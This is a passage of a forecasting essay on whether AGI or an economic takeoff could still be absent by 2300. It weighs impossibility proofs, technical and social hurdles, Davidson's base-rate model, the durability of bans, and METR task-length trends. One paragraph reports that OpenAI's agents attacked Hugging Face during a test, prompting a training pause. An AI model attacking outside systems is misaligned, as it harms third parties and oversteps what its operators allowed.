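They see a similar gap in machine learning. Training finds a program that makes few errors on past examples, but the program can be relied on to do as well on future examples only if they come from the same probability distribution. They argue that because human life isn't ergodic, the future will always differ from the training data, so good past results don't guarantee good future ones.

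But the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a system will fail. People also learn from a limited past and have no guarantee about the future. Peters's bet isn't ergodic either, but a few lines of code can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but the example still shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model, so their argument depends entirely on their second premise.

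A partial model of the mind might also be enough for AGI. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a machine's emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures only part of the weather. But AGI only has to match what people can do, and it doesn't have to reproduce anyone's mind to do that, just as a forecasting program can outperform a human forecaster without reproducing the atmosphere.

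Landgrebe and Smith's most testable premise comes from an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), in which they argued that mathematics can't model how people behave in conversation, and that AGI requires such a model. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, which refutes the premise if it means that no program can converse competently. The premise survives if it means only that no program can converse exactly as a person would, but then it isn't clear why AGI would need to.

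In 2026 they made a new prediction, that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training data. Yet they acknowledge that models have some success on such tests. In one of their examples, a set of programming problems built from private code, leading models solved roughly 23 percent of the problems when the set came out. They also accept that flawed benchmarks weaken the evidence for machine intelligence but don't show that it is impossible.

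### The brain as an existing physical system

The usual reply to claims that human-level AI is impossible is that the human brain is a physical object that already does everything AGI would have to do. Landgrebe and Smith set out a formal version of this reply. The brain is a finite physical system that changes according to physical laws. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 the principle that a universal quantum computer can simulate any such system. A computer could therefore, in principle, simulate a brain.

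Landgrebe and Smith agree that the mind is entirely physical, but they have three objections:

- Deutsch's principle is a conjecture that nobody has proved.
- A simulation would need the equations and the exact starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure.
- Even a perfect simulation would follow only one course of events, so it couldn't predict the open world around it.

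The last objection sets too high a standard, since people can't predict the open world either. A simulated brain that handled surprises as well as the original would already have the abilities of AGI. The objection about particles is much stronger, but only against copying a brain particle by particle. Engineers may need far less detail, and may not need to copy a brain at all. Evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of one, and engineers can train a neural network without knowing in advance how the finished system will work.

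Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. So a physical mechanism can do what they think no computer can. For AGI to be impossible, the brain would have to do something essential that no computer can imitate with a reasonable amount of resources, or people would have to be unable to ever find the right program. Neither is absurd, but nobody has shown that either is true.

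If Landgrebe and Smith were right, human-level AI would never be built. The existence of human brains makes that improbable, and the 10 percent probability that Davidson initially gave to AGI being impossible seems, if anything, too high. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human brains, but engineers can't tell from the existence of brains whether they will need 20 years or 500 to build human-level AI.

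### A proof that learning human behaviour is infeasible

Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. Landgrebe and Smith point out that this theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to prove that no learning method can find the right network for human behaviour in a feasible amount of time. They assume that thinking is a form of computation, so they accept that AGI is possible in principle.

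They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs of a situation s and a behaviour b. The engineer wants a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s, and n is the length of the longest description of a situation. The fraction is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some power of 1/n. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, the program only has to beat 5 percent by this small margin.

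The proof works by contradiction, and starts from a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable. Someone receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, together with a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. As the inputs get longer, finding out which is true takes an astronomical amount of computing. (Like most results of this kind, this depends on the unproved but widely held belief that certain hard problems have no fast solution.)

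If the engineer had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first possibility would be true, and otherwise the second. This would make the puzzle easy to solve, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist. They call any AI built in the next few decades a "decoy" that may look human-like but fails in exponentially many situations.

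Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to what the proof counts as data. The examples come from human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof they can come from any distribution that a fast program can generate, even one unlike anything people do. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on Hirahara's puzzle, so there is no contradiction. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

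Applied to photographs, the same proof would show that no computer can feasibly learn to label the pictures in ImageNet, a large public collection, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Computers can learn these tasks because the data have structure and engineers choose learning systems whose built-in assumptions suit it. Human behaviour is highly structured too. Chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

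Defenders of the proof could look for human behaviour that really is unlearnable. If people encrypt messages with a secret, random key that they use only once, no system can learn to predict the result. But other people can't predict it either, so AGI wouldn't need to. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn human behaviour in general, not that they can.

Children are also a problem for the proof, since they learn to behave like people from about twenty years of experience. Evolution has built a great deal into them, but the proof doesn't take this kind of head start into account.

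If the proof did apply to human behaviour, it would support the view that no method that learns from examples will produce human-level AI for centuries, but it would not apply to brain emulation. As it stands, it gives no reason to expect a long delay. No test of an actual system could refute the theorem, because it concerns what happens as situations become ever more complex. But van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing systems fail even the low standard in the formula. That is hard to believe of current chatbots, which usually reply sensibly, whereas a random string of letters would almost never be a sensible reply.

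### Technical and social hurdles

Writing in The Gradient, Ramani and Wang accept that AI may transform the economy. But they argue that it would first have to overcome technical hurdles, social hurdles and economic bottlenecks, and that overcoming only some of these may not be enough.

Their technical hurdles include robotics, where progress has been much slower than in language. Tying shoelaces, for example, is easy for a child but very hard for a robot. Another hurdle is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words. A written recipe doesn't make someone a good cook, and many experts have never recorded what they know. AI might have to acquire this knowledge through practice, which is difficult when mistakes can do serious harm, as in running a multinational company or teaching a child to swim.

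The social hurdles affect technology that already works. Automatic trains have existed for decades, yet London pays its Underground drivers nearly twice the national median wage. Ramani and Wang also mention the American ban on commercial supersonic flight and the failure of nuclear power to increase its share of the world's energy since the 1990s.

Some of their technical points from 2023 look much weaker now. They cited warnings that another tenfold increase in computing power would be impractical and that high-quality text might run out by 2026. They also saw it as significant that OpenAI had no immediate plans to train GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Text may still run short, but models have kept improving so far.

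The points about robotics and tacit knowledge have held up better. Neural networks can learn some tacit skills from examples, without anyone stating the rules, but this works best where examples are plentiful and mistakes have minor consequences. These points are good reasons to expect AGI later than AI companies predict, but much weaker reasons to expect that robots will still struggle to tie shoelaces in 2200, and Ramani and Wang don't claim that they will.

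### Multiplying the chances of many steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, turn a list of hurdles into a number. They divide the path to transformative AGI into steps, estimate the chance of each one assuming that all the earlier steps succeed, and multiply. They put the chance of suitable algorithms by 2043 at 60 percent, fast enough training at 40 percent, and a running cost below $25 an hour at 16 percent. These three steps alone reduce the probability to

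0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 = 0.038

or just under 4 percent. Further technical steps reduce it to about 1 percent, and the risk that events such as wars or new regulations derail progress brings it down to 0.4 percent.

A critic in the forum discussion of the paper objects that many of these steps may not be necessary. For example, algorithms much better than the brain's could make up for expensive hardware, and cheap hardware could make up for poor algorithms. If five independent random numbers are each equally likely to be above or below their average, the chance that all five are above average is about 3 percent, but the chance that their sum is above average can be 50 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they expect AI to surpass the brain in some respects, and that each of their estimates already assumes success in the earlier steps.

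Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but the later ones are very hard to estimate. If the first few steps succeed, this suggests that the whole project is easier than it seemed, so the later steps should become much more likely. Suppose there are ten steps, and someone thinks it equally likely that AGI is fairly easy, with a 90 percent chance at each step, or hard, with a 30 percent chance. The average chance at each step is 60 percent, and multiplying ten of these averages gives 0.6 percent. The correct answer is about 17 percent, almost thirty times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that AGI is fairly easy.

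Even if the 0.4 percent estimate is right, it is weak evidence about whether a takeoff will happen by 2300. Several of the low estimates behind it depend on the 2043 deadline. For instance, if AGI algorithms were invented in 2038, only about five years would remain for training in the real world. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think suitable algorithms will probably exist by 2043, and a later deadline would make almost every other step more likely too. Their argument supports the claim that AGI won't arrive within twenty years, which is compatible with a takeoff in 2080.

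Some of the evidence in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" is out of date, though no result from 2025 or 2026 can refute its forecast. The paper reviews 31 predictions about self-driving cars by people in the industry and finds that all 27 whose dates had passed were wrong. It also states that engineers had "comprehensively failed" to make AI drivers. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. The industry's predictions were too early by years or decades, which is a short time in a forecast to 2300.

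### Language models and other methods

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that text contains only a small part of what people and animals learn about the physical world, and that predicting the next word doesn't give a system the reliable understanding of its actions' effects that it needs to plan well. He favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next in the world.

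The main reply is that "language model" now covers much more than it used to. Companies also train these models on images, and reward them for solving problems and completing long tasks. Such models can now do hours of programming work, which counts against the claim that they can't plan. Programming is weaker evidence of how well they understand physical objects, where LeCun's argument is more convincing.

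LeCun's argument supports only the conclusion that the present method won't produce human-level AI. He is working on an alternative because he expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually. Even if no current system led there, researchers would have more than 270 years to find another approach before 2300.

### Limits to self-improvement

In theory, AI that automated AI research might quickly improve itself enough to overcome the remaining hurdles. Ramani and Wang answer that automating AI research involves many of the same hurdles, and suggest that these may have to be overcome first.

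The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, which is essentially Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He thinks self-improvement would probably slow down because good ideas become harder to find, the slowest part of research holds back the rest, and hardware has physical limits.

Self-improvement could stall if AI research follows the pattern that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy. Suppose it does, and every improvement in AI increases research effort by the same percentage. After an initial doubling of effort, AI would improve by 26 percent, then by a further 8 percent, then by 2.6 percent, and the total improvement would never exceed 41 percent. If each doubling of effort instead made AI more than twice as good, each improvement would be larger than the last.

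Research on AI software may have much higher returns than research in general, so the economy-wide figures could be misleading. Self-improvement also doesn't have to rely on software alone, since income from AI can pay for more chips to run more AI researchers. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion within months, but a weak reason to expect centuries without a takeoff. AI already does part of the work at AI companies, but this doesn't show whether self-improvement will lead to a takeoff, because progress could speed up at first and still stall later.

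## Base rates from ambitious technologies

Nobody has shown that AGI is impossible, and nobody knows how many steps remain before researchers can build it. Forecasters can still set the details of AI aside and ask how long other ambitious technologies took. No earlier project closely resembles AGI, so the answer is only a starting point, but forecasters can use this method to estimate a probability for 2300 as easily as for 2036.

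### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. After N trials with S successes, his rule of succession gives the next trial a chance of

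(S + 1) / (N + 2)

We can apply the rule to AI by counting each year as a trial and the arrival of AGI as a success. The field dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2026 there will have been 70 trials and, barring a surprise, no successes. The rule then gives AGI a 1 in 72 chance of arriving in 2027. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 1 in 73 for 2028, and so on.

These figures look sensible, but the rule also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Anyone who knew how rarely ambitious research succeeds that fast should have rejected these estimates. Using monthly instead of yearly trials also raises the ten-year figure to 99 percent, though the length of a trial should make no difference.

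Seventy failures have corrected much of this optimism, but not all of it. Davidson points out that under Laplace's rule, the failures so far are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, although people had good reason to expect a long wait before they started trying to build it. He compares this to expecting a month-old building to stand for one more month. Most buildings last for decades, which is a better guide than this one's age. The 36 percent chance that steady growth lasts until 2300 has the same weakness, because it was based only on how long that growth has already lasted.

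### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the initial 50 percent with a first-trial probability that he takes from the history of other technologies. If that probability is 1/m, the chance of success after N failures is

1 / (m + N)

With m at 300, the chance starts at 1 in 300 and falls to 1 in 370 after 70 failures. He calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses some general knowledge of technology but none of how AI works. The forecaster also has to choose a start date, a definition of a trial, and how much weight to give each failure.

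He estimated the first-trial probability from four groups of precedents, which forecasters call reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of established scientific fields | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | At least 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Probably two cases, farming and industry | At most 1/130 |
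| Other transformative technologies now in development | About ten projects, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected per decade | At most 1/100 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | How long they stayed unsolved | About 1/170 |

Davidson gave the most weight to the goals of scientific fields. Open Philanthropy's shorter summary includes some very fast successes. In 1930, physicists didn't know of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. Powered flight went from nothing in 1900 to jumbo jets and a Moon landing in 1969. But these examples are famous because they succeeded, and a list of 11 successes doesn't show how many similar projects failed. Davidson's cautious estimate is partly an attempt to correct for that.

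The figure for transformative technologies depends heavily on Davidson's assumption that such changes are more likely in years when technology in general improves faster. Two cases in 10,000 years would otherwise suggest a chance of about 1 in 5,000 a year, but this assumption raised the estimate for 1957 to between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considered them the least relevant because proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

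He settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, which implies a 25 percent chance of success in the first century of work. He thought someone else could reasonably choose a figure three times higher or lower.

His final estimates combine several versions of the model, with more weight on those that the lack of AGI so far had surprised least.

| Input | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
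|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial chance that AGI is impossible | 20 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Weight on counting trials in years | 50 percent | 30 percent | 10 percent |
| Weight on counting trials in researchers | 30 percent | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Weight on counting trials in computing power | None | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| AGI by 2036 | 1 percent | 8 percent | 18 percent |
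| AGI by 2100 | 5 percent | 20 percent | 35 percent |

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the central estimate implies that the chance of AGI reaches 10 percent in about 2044 and 50 percent some time after 2100.

### The chance of no AGI by 2300

Davidson's estimates stop at 2100, but extending the yearly version is easy. Let b be m − 1. After n failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (b + n) / (b + n + 1). To find the chance that every year from 2027 to 2300 fails, multiply 274 of these fractions together:

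(b + 70)/(b + 71) × (b + 71)/(b + 72) × … × (b + 343)/(b + 344)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

(b + 70) / (b + 344)

The last column of the table adds a 10 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible, and raises that chance as the failures accumulate.

| First-trial probability | AGI in 2027 | No AGI by 2100 | No AGI by 2300 | No AGI by 2300, if AGI may be impossible |
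|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4 percent | 49 percent | 21 percent | 91 percent |
| 1/100 | 0.6 percent | 70 percent | 38 percent | 48 percent |
| 1/300 | 0.3 percent | 83 percent | 57 percent | 63 percent |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1 percent | 94 percent | 80 percent | 82 percent |

The jump from 21 to 91 percent in the top row is another reason to reject Laplace's rule. Under the rule, AGI would probably arrive almost at once if it were possible, so 70 years without it raise the probability that it is impossible from 10 to 89 percent. That is far too strong a conclusion to draw from 70 years of work on a very hard problem.

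In the other rows, the failures make little difference. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of another 274 years without AGI would be 52 percent if the work had just begun, and 70 years of failure raise it to 57 percent. The long history of failed attempts is therefore a weak argument that AGI is centuries away. People who believe it is need a reason to have expected an extremely long wait from the start.

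The start date also makes a modest difference. Davidson considered starting in 2000, roughly when a computer as powerful as the brain first became affordable by his colleague's estimate, which lowers the 57 percent to 54. Someone could also argue for starting in 5000 BCE, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Because technology advanced slowly for most of that time, Davidson counts the period before 1956 as only 139 to 220 modern years. Including those years raises the figure to between 65 and 68 percent.

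The remaining choice is how quickly failures should reduce confidence. Davidson expresses this as a number of imaginary successes seen before the first trial, which he calls virtual successes. The formulas above use one virtual success. Using half a virtual success makes each failure count twice as much and raises the chance of no AGI by 2300 from 57 to 67 percent. The first-trial probability matters more than any of these choices, since varying it within Davidson's preferred range moves the result from 38 to 80 percent.

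### Counting researchers instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in all the AI research ever done. He uses percentages because he has little idea how much work AGI needs, and because ideas get harder to find.

American research as a whole has grown by about 4.3 percent a year, so he counts a year of growth at that rate as one ordinary trial. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11 percent a year over two decades. If the number of AI researchers grew at the same rate, AI research has completed roughly 2.5 trials a year. This growth can't continue for centuries, and the table shows how much the estimate depends on when it ends. The table uses a first-trial probability of 1/300 for each ordinary trial.

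| Growth in the number of AI researchers | No AGI by 2100 | No AGI by 2300 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 percent until 2100, then none | 72 percent | 65 percent |
| 11 percent until 2036, then 4.3 percent | 81 percent | 60 percent |
| 11 percent until 2036, then none | 87 percent | 82 percent |
| Counting calendar years instead | 83 percent | 57 percent |

Fast growth makes AGI likely to arrive sooner. If it lasts until 2100, the chance of AGI by then is 28 percent, compared with 17 percent when each calendar year counts as one trial. But fast growth also means that past failures represent more attempts, so they count more heavily against AGI. Once growth stops, a constant number of researchers adds a smaller percentage to the existing work each year. If growth ended in 2036, the yearly chance of AGI would fall from 0.5 percent that year to 0.06 percent in 2100 and 0.015 percent in 2300.

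The number of human researchers could not keep growing for long. At 11 percent a year, it would be more than 2,000 times today's number by 2100, and the scenario in the second row of the table requires about 190,000 times today's number by 2300. AI systems that did research could keep the effort growing, but the model includes only people.

In one of Davidson's own examples, the number of researchers grows by 12.9 percent a year until 2100 and then stays constant. This version gives a 40 percent chance that AGI takes more than 150 years of work and a 28 percent chance that it takes more than 1.2 million years. If AGI hasn't arrived after 150 years, there is therefore a 70 percent chance that it will take more than 1.2 million. This is hard to believe, but it follows from the formula, which makes each doubling of all past research no more likely to succeed than the one before, even if the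 doubling takes a hundred thousand years of careful work.

### When computing power stops growing so fast

Davidson's third way of counting trials uses the computing power developers spend training their largest AI system. A study of image recognition found that better methods had cut the computing needed for a given result 44-fold in seven years. Total AI research had roughly doubled in that time, so he inferred that one doubling of research was equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. A 20 percent rise in computing power then counts as about one ordinary trial.

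Computing power has grown much faster than that, first because chips became cheaper and later because companies also spent far more. This is why Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 15 percent when he counted computing power and 4 percent when he counted years.

Spending can't keep growing so quickly for long. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and that cost doubles every year, it will exceed the world's present annual output within 17 years. Forecasters disagree about when the slowdown will begin. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers could probably keep enlarging their training runs at the recent pace until 2030, if they could get enough electricity and chips. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on computing power, the philosopher Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027. Davidson forecast in 2021 that spending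 on the largest run would level off in 2036 at $1 billion, a figure that looks low given what companies now spend on data centres.

A disagreement of a few years matters little for a forecast to 2300. After spending levels off, computing power can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper. Davidson assumed the cost of computing would then halve every 2.5 years, so another millionfold increase would take 50 years.

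Suppose the largest training run today uses 1,000 times as much computing as GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that held the record in 2020. Davidson's main method then gives an 11 percent chance of AGI during the next millionfold increase in computing. He also tried an estimate from biology, which assumes a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives by the time a training run uses as much computing as evolution needed to produce the human brain. That raises the chance for the same increase to 19 percent.

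Both methods assume that each tenfold increase in computing is less likely to produce AGI than the last. Davidson also considered spreading the probability evenly over every tenfold increase from the computing a brain does in two weeks to the amount evolution used, leaving 20 percent for the possibility that AGI needs more than that. The chance of AGI during the next millionfold increase is then 31 percent. Since the amount of computing is the same, the gap between 11 and 31 percent comes entirely from assumptions about how hard AGI is.

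If computing power is the main cause of progress, AGI is most likely to arrive while computing power is growing fast, and if it hasn't arrived by the time that growth slows, the wait could be very long. This is a good reason to expect the yearly chance of AGI to fall later this century, but not to zero, because researchers could still find better methods or run more experiments on the machines they already had. Davidson's definition, however, implies a chance of zero if the largest training run stops growing.

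### Technologies that stalled

Physicists began serious work on fusion power in the early 1950s. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. More than 70 years after the work began, no fusion plant sells electricity. The goal was always physically possible, as the Sun shows, and governments paid for decades of research. Fusion is therefore a close parallel to the claim that AGI is possible but will arrive very late, and a base rate for ambitious scientific goals should include it even though it hasn't succeeded yet.

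In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, although the lasers used far more electricity than the reaction released. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a start in 1951, Davidson's formula would give fusion power a 1 in 375 chance of arriving in 2027, whether or not that experiment had worked. Most physicists would probably put the chance of fusion power by 2300 well above the 42 percent that the formula implies.

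Supersonic airliners stalled for a different reason. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has flown a supersonic passenger service since. Engineers had solved the technical problem, but the aircraft was noisy and burned a lot of fuel, and too few people would pay the fares. AI could stall in the same way if it matched human workers but cost more than they do, in which case it wouldn't meet the definition of AGI. But computing has been getting cheaper for decades, while the energy needed to push an aircraft through the air at twice the speed of sound has hardly changed.

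AI research has stalled at least twice, in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s. Funders lost patience when results fell short of what researchers had promised, and the field shrank. These periods, known as AI winters, each lasted roughly a decade or less. The yearly version of Davidson's model counts them as full years of failure, although little work took place. Another winter could easily follow if companies failed to earn back what they've spent on data centres. But to delay AGI until 2300, it would have to last about 30 times as long as the earlier ones, or be followed by a long series of others.

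These cases make a delay of 50 or 100 years believable. None of them can show that a possible and valuable technology will remain undeveloped for three centuries, because modern research has not existed for much longer than that.

### Holding AI back for centuries

Human cloning is probably the best example of a technology that people have chosen not to use. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Dozens of countries then banned human cloning, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby in almost 30 years. But countries give up little by banning cloning, because few parents want it and allowing it would bring no obvious advantage for at least a generation. AGI, by contrast, would quickly offer companies and armies large advantages.

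Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because they offered the prospect of military power. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for about two decades. The treaty had no inspection system. A ban on AGI would need a very good one, since a single successful violation could end the ban.

Restraint has occasionally lasted for centuries within one country. From the 1630s to the 1850s, Japan's rulers banned their subjects from traveling abroad and restricted the building of ocean-going ships. They controlled the whole country and for a long time faced little outside pressure. The policy collapsed after American warships arrived with technology Japan had not developed. A worldwide ban on AGI would have no outsiders to break it, but it would need every government to keep cooperating.

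In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. A halt until 2300 would last more than 7,000 times as long. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI stopped training its latest models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. The company had no intention of giving up AGI.

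The proposals made in the same year mostly aim to slow AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Even if everyone agreed to all three, they might delay AGI by only a few years. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House that September is voluntary. These steps could lead to a stricter system, but they are weak evidence that governments would support a permanent one.

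Erdil and Besiroglu point out that cheaper training makes rules harder to enforce, and this matters even more over centuries. If costs halved every 2.5 years, training that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million after 25 years and $1,000 after 50. Inspectors can watch a few hundred large data centres, but eventually they would have to watch ordinary computers, or governments would have to stop chips from improving. Better training methods would lower the cost further.

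A ban would have to be very stable as well. If it had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting 274 years would be only 6 percent. To have an even chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk of failure could be no higher than about 0.25 percent, or one failure every 400 years on average. Few governments have lasted that long, let alone agreements between them. If there is a 20 percent chance that governments will agree to a worldwide ban before anyone builds AGI, and the ban has a 1 percent yearly risk of failure, the chance of a ban that begins soon and lasts until 2300 is about 1.3 percent. A deliberate halt therefore adds little to the probability of a future without a takeoff, unless a disaster makes people far more determined to stop AGI than they are now.

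### Objections to the method

Critics often object that research is not a series of independent attempts. AGI could hardly have arrived in 1957, because it depends on later advances. Davidson tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, some of which researchers may already have completed. When he kept the chance of success in the first century the same, these models agreed with the simple one to within a factor of two after a few decades. For example, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, requiring 100 achievements raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 percent to 6.9 percent.

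The probability of AGI is lower if we know that several hard, unrelated problems remain. Under Laplace's rule with 64 failures, the chance of solving one remaining problem by 2036 is 20 percent, but the chance of solving three is 0.8 percent. By 2300, the chances are 81 and 53 percent. A list of unsolved problems is a much better argument against AGI in the next decade than against AGI in the next three centuries. The argument is also weaker if the problems are related, as problems in the same field usually are.

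The choice of precedents is harder to defend. Reviewers of Davidson's work suggested comparing AGI with ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, which would give a much lower first-trial probability. These seem poor comparisons, because human brains already show that general intelligence is possible and a large, well-funded field is working towards it. But no rule determines which comparisons are fair, and the choice affects the result. Tripling the first-trial probability lowers the chance of no AGI by 2300 from 57 percent to 38 percent, and cutting it to a third raises that chance to 78 percent.

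The shape of the curve is an even bigger problem for a forecast this long. Davidson's formula always leaves a long tail, since every failure lowers the chance of success in the next trial. He acknowledges that it can't represent the view that AGI is nearly certain to arrive by a particular date or level of computing power. Someone who thinks we will almost certainly understand the brain well enough to copy it by 2250 should therefore not use this formula for 2300. The figure of 57 percent partly reflects the assumption that there is no such deadline.

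The most serious objection to the method is that it leaves out everything AI research has achieved. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956 who receives only yearly figures for researchers and computing power, along with the news that AGI has not arrived. In 2021, he thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, because AI systems were still so far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8 to 4.6 percent. But the method also leaves out evidence of progress. It counts 2026 as a failure just like 1976, although AI systems can now do far more. For a forecast of the next 20 years, that omission is serious enough that the base rate should have little influence on its own.

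## What AI systems can do now and what they have added to output

Recent progress in AI, which base rates leave out, is the strongest evidence against a takeoff being centuries away. So far, that progress has hardly changed how fast the economy grows.

### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. As METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, researchers time experts on a set of software and reasoning tasks, then give the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long experts take, that it has a 50 percent chance of completing.

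Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, but its January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days (METR 2026). Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecast was soon out of date. She had expected time horizons to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 reached about half that within weeks.

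By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of the original tasks took the people it hired eight hours or less (METR 2026), so the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even the lower end of the interval implies that time horizons doubled about every five months over the year.

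*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that the systems have nearly as much trouble with a 2-minute task as with a 30-minute one, so increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the progress before 2025 was therefore less impressive than it looked. The time-horizon scale works much better above 30 minutes, the range that includes the growth from 1 hour to 12.

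A working life is about 80,000 hours. In a simple extrapolation, time horizons would have to grow 5,000-fold from 16 hours to reach that length, which is a little over 12 doublings. This would take about four years at one doubling every four months, while at one every ten years it would take until around 2150. For time horizons to stay below a working life until the forecast ends in 2300, each doubling would have to take more than 22 years.

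A system with a very long time horizon on METR's tasks might still be unable to do most jobs. Software tasks usually have a clear goal, and a computer can check the result. Companies train their models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so progress tends to be fastest where success is easy to check. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

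*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR has since added. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

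Performance on real work seems to lag too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside the companies. He finds that their systems can handle only much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizon on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecast. Staff may give messier jobs to better models, which would hide some of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

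These results are good reasons to doubt that AI will replace researchers within a year or two. They are much weaker reasons to think it will take centuries, because a poor score on judgement in 2026 doesn't show how fast AI's judgement is improving.

### Hard mathematics and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

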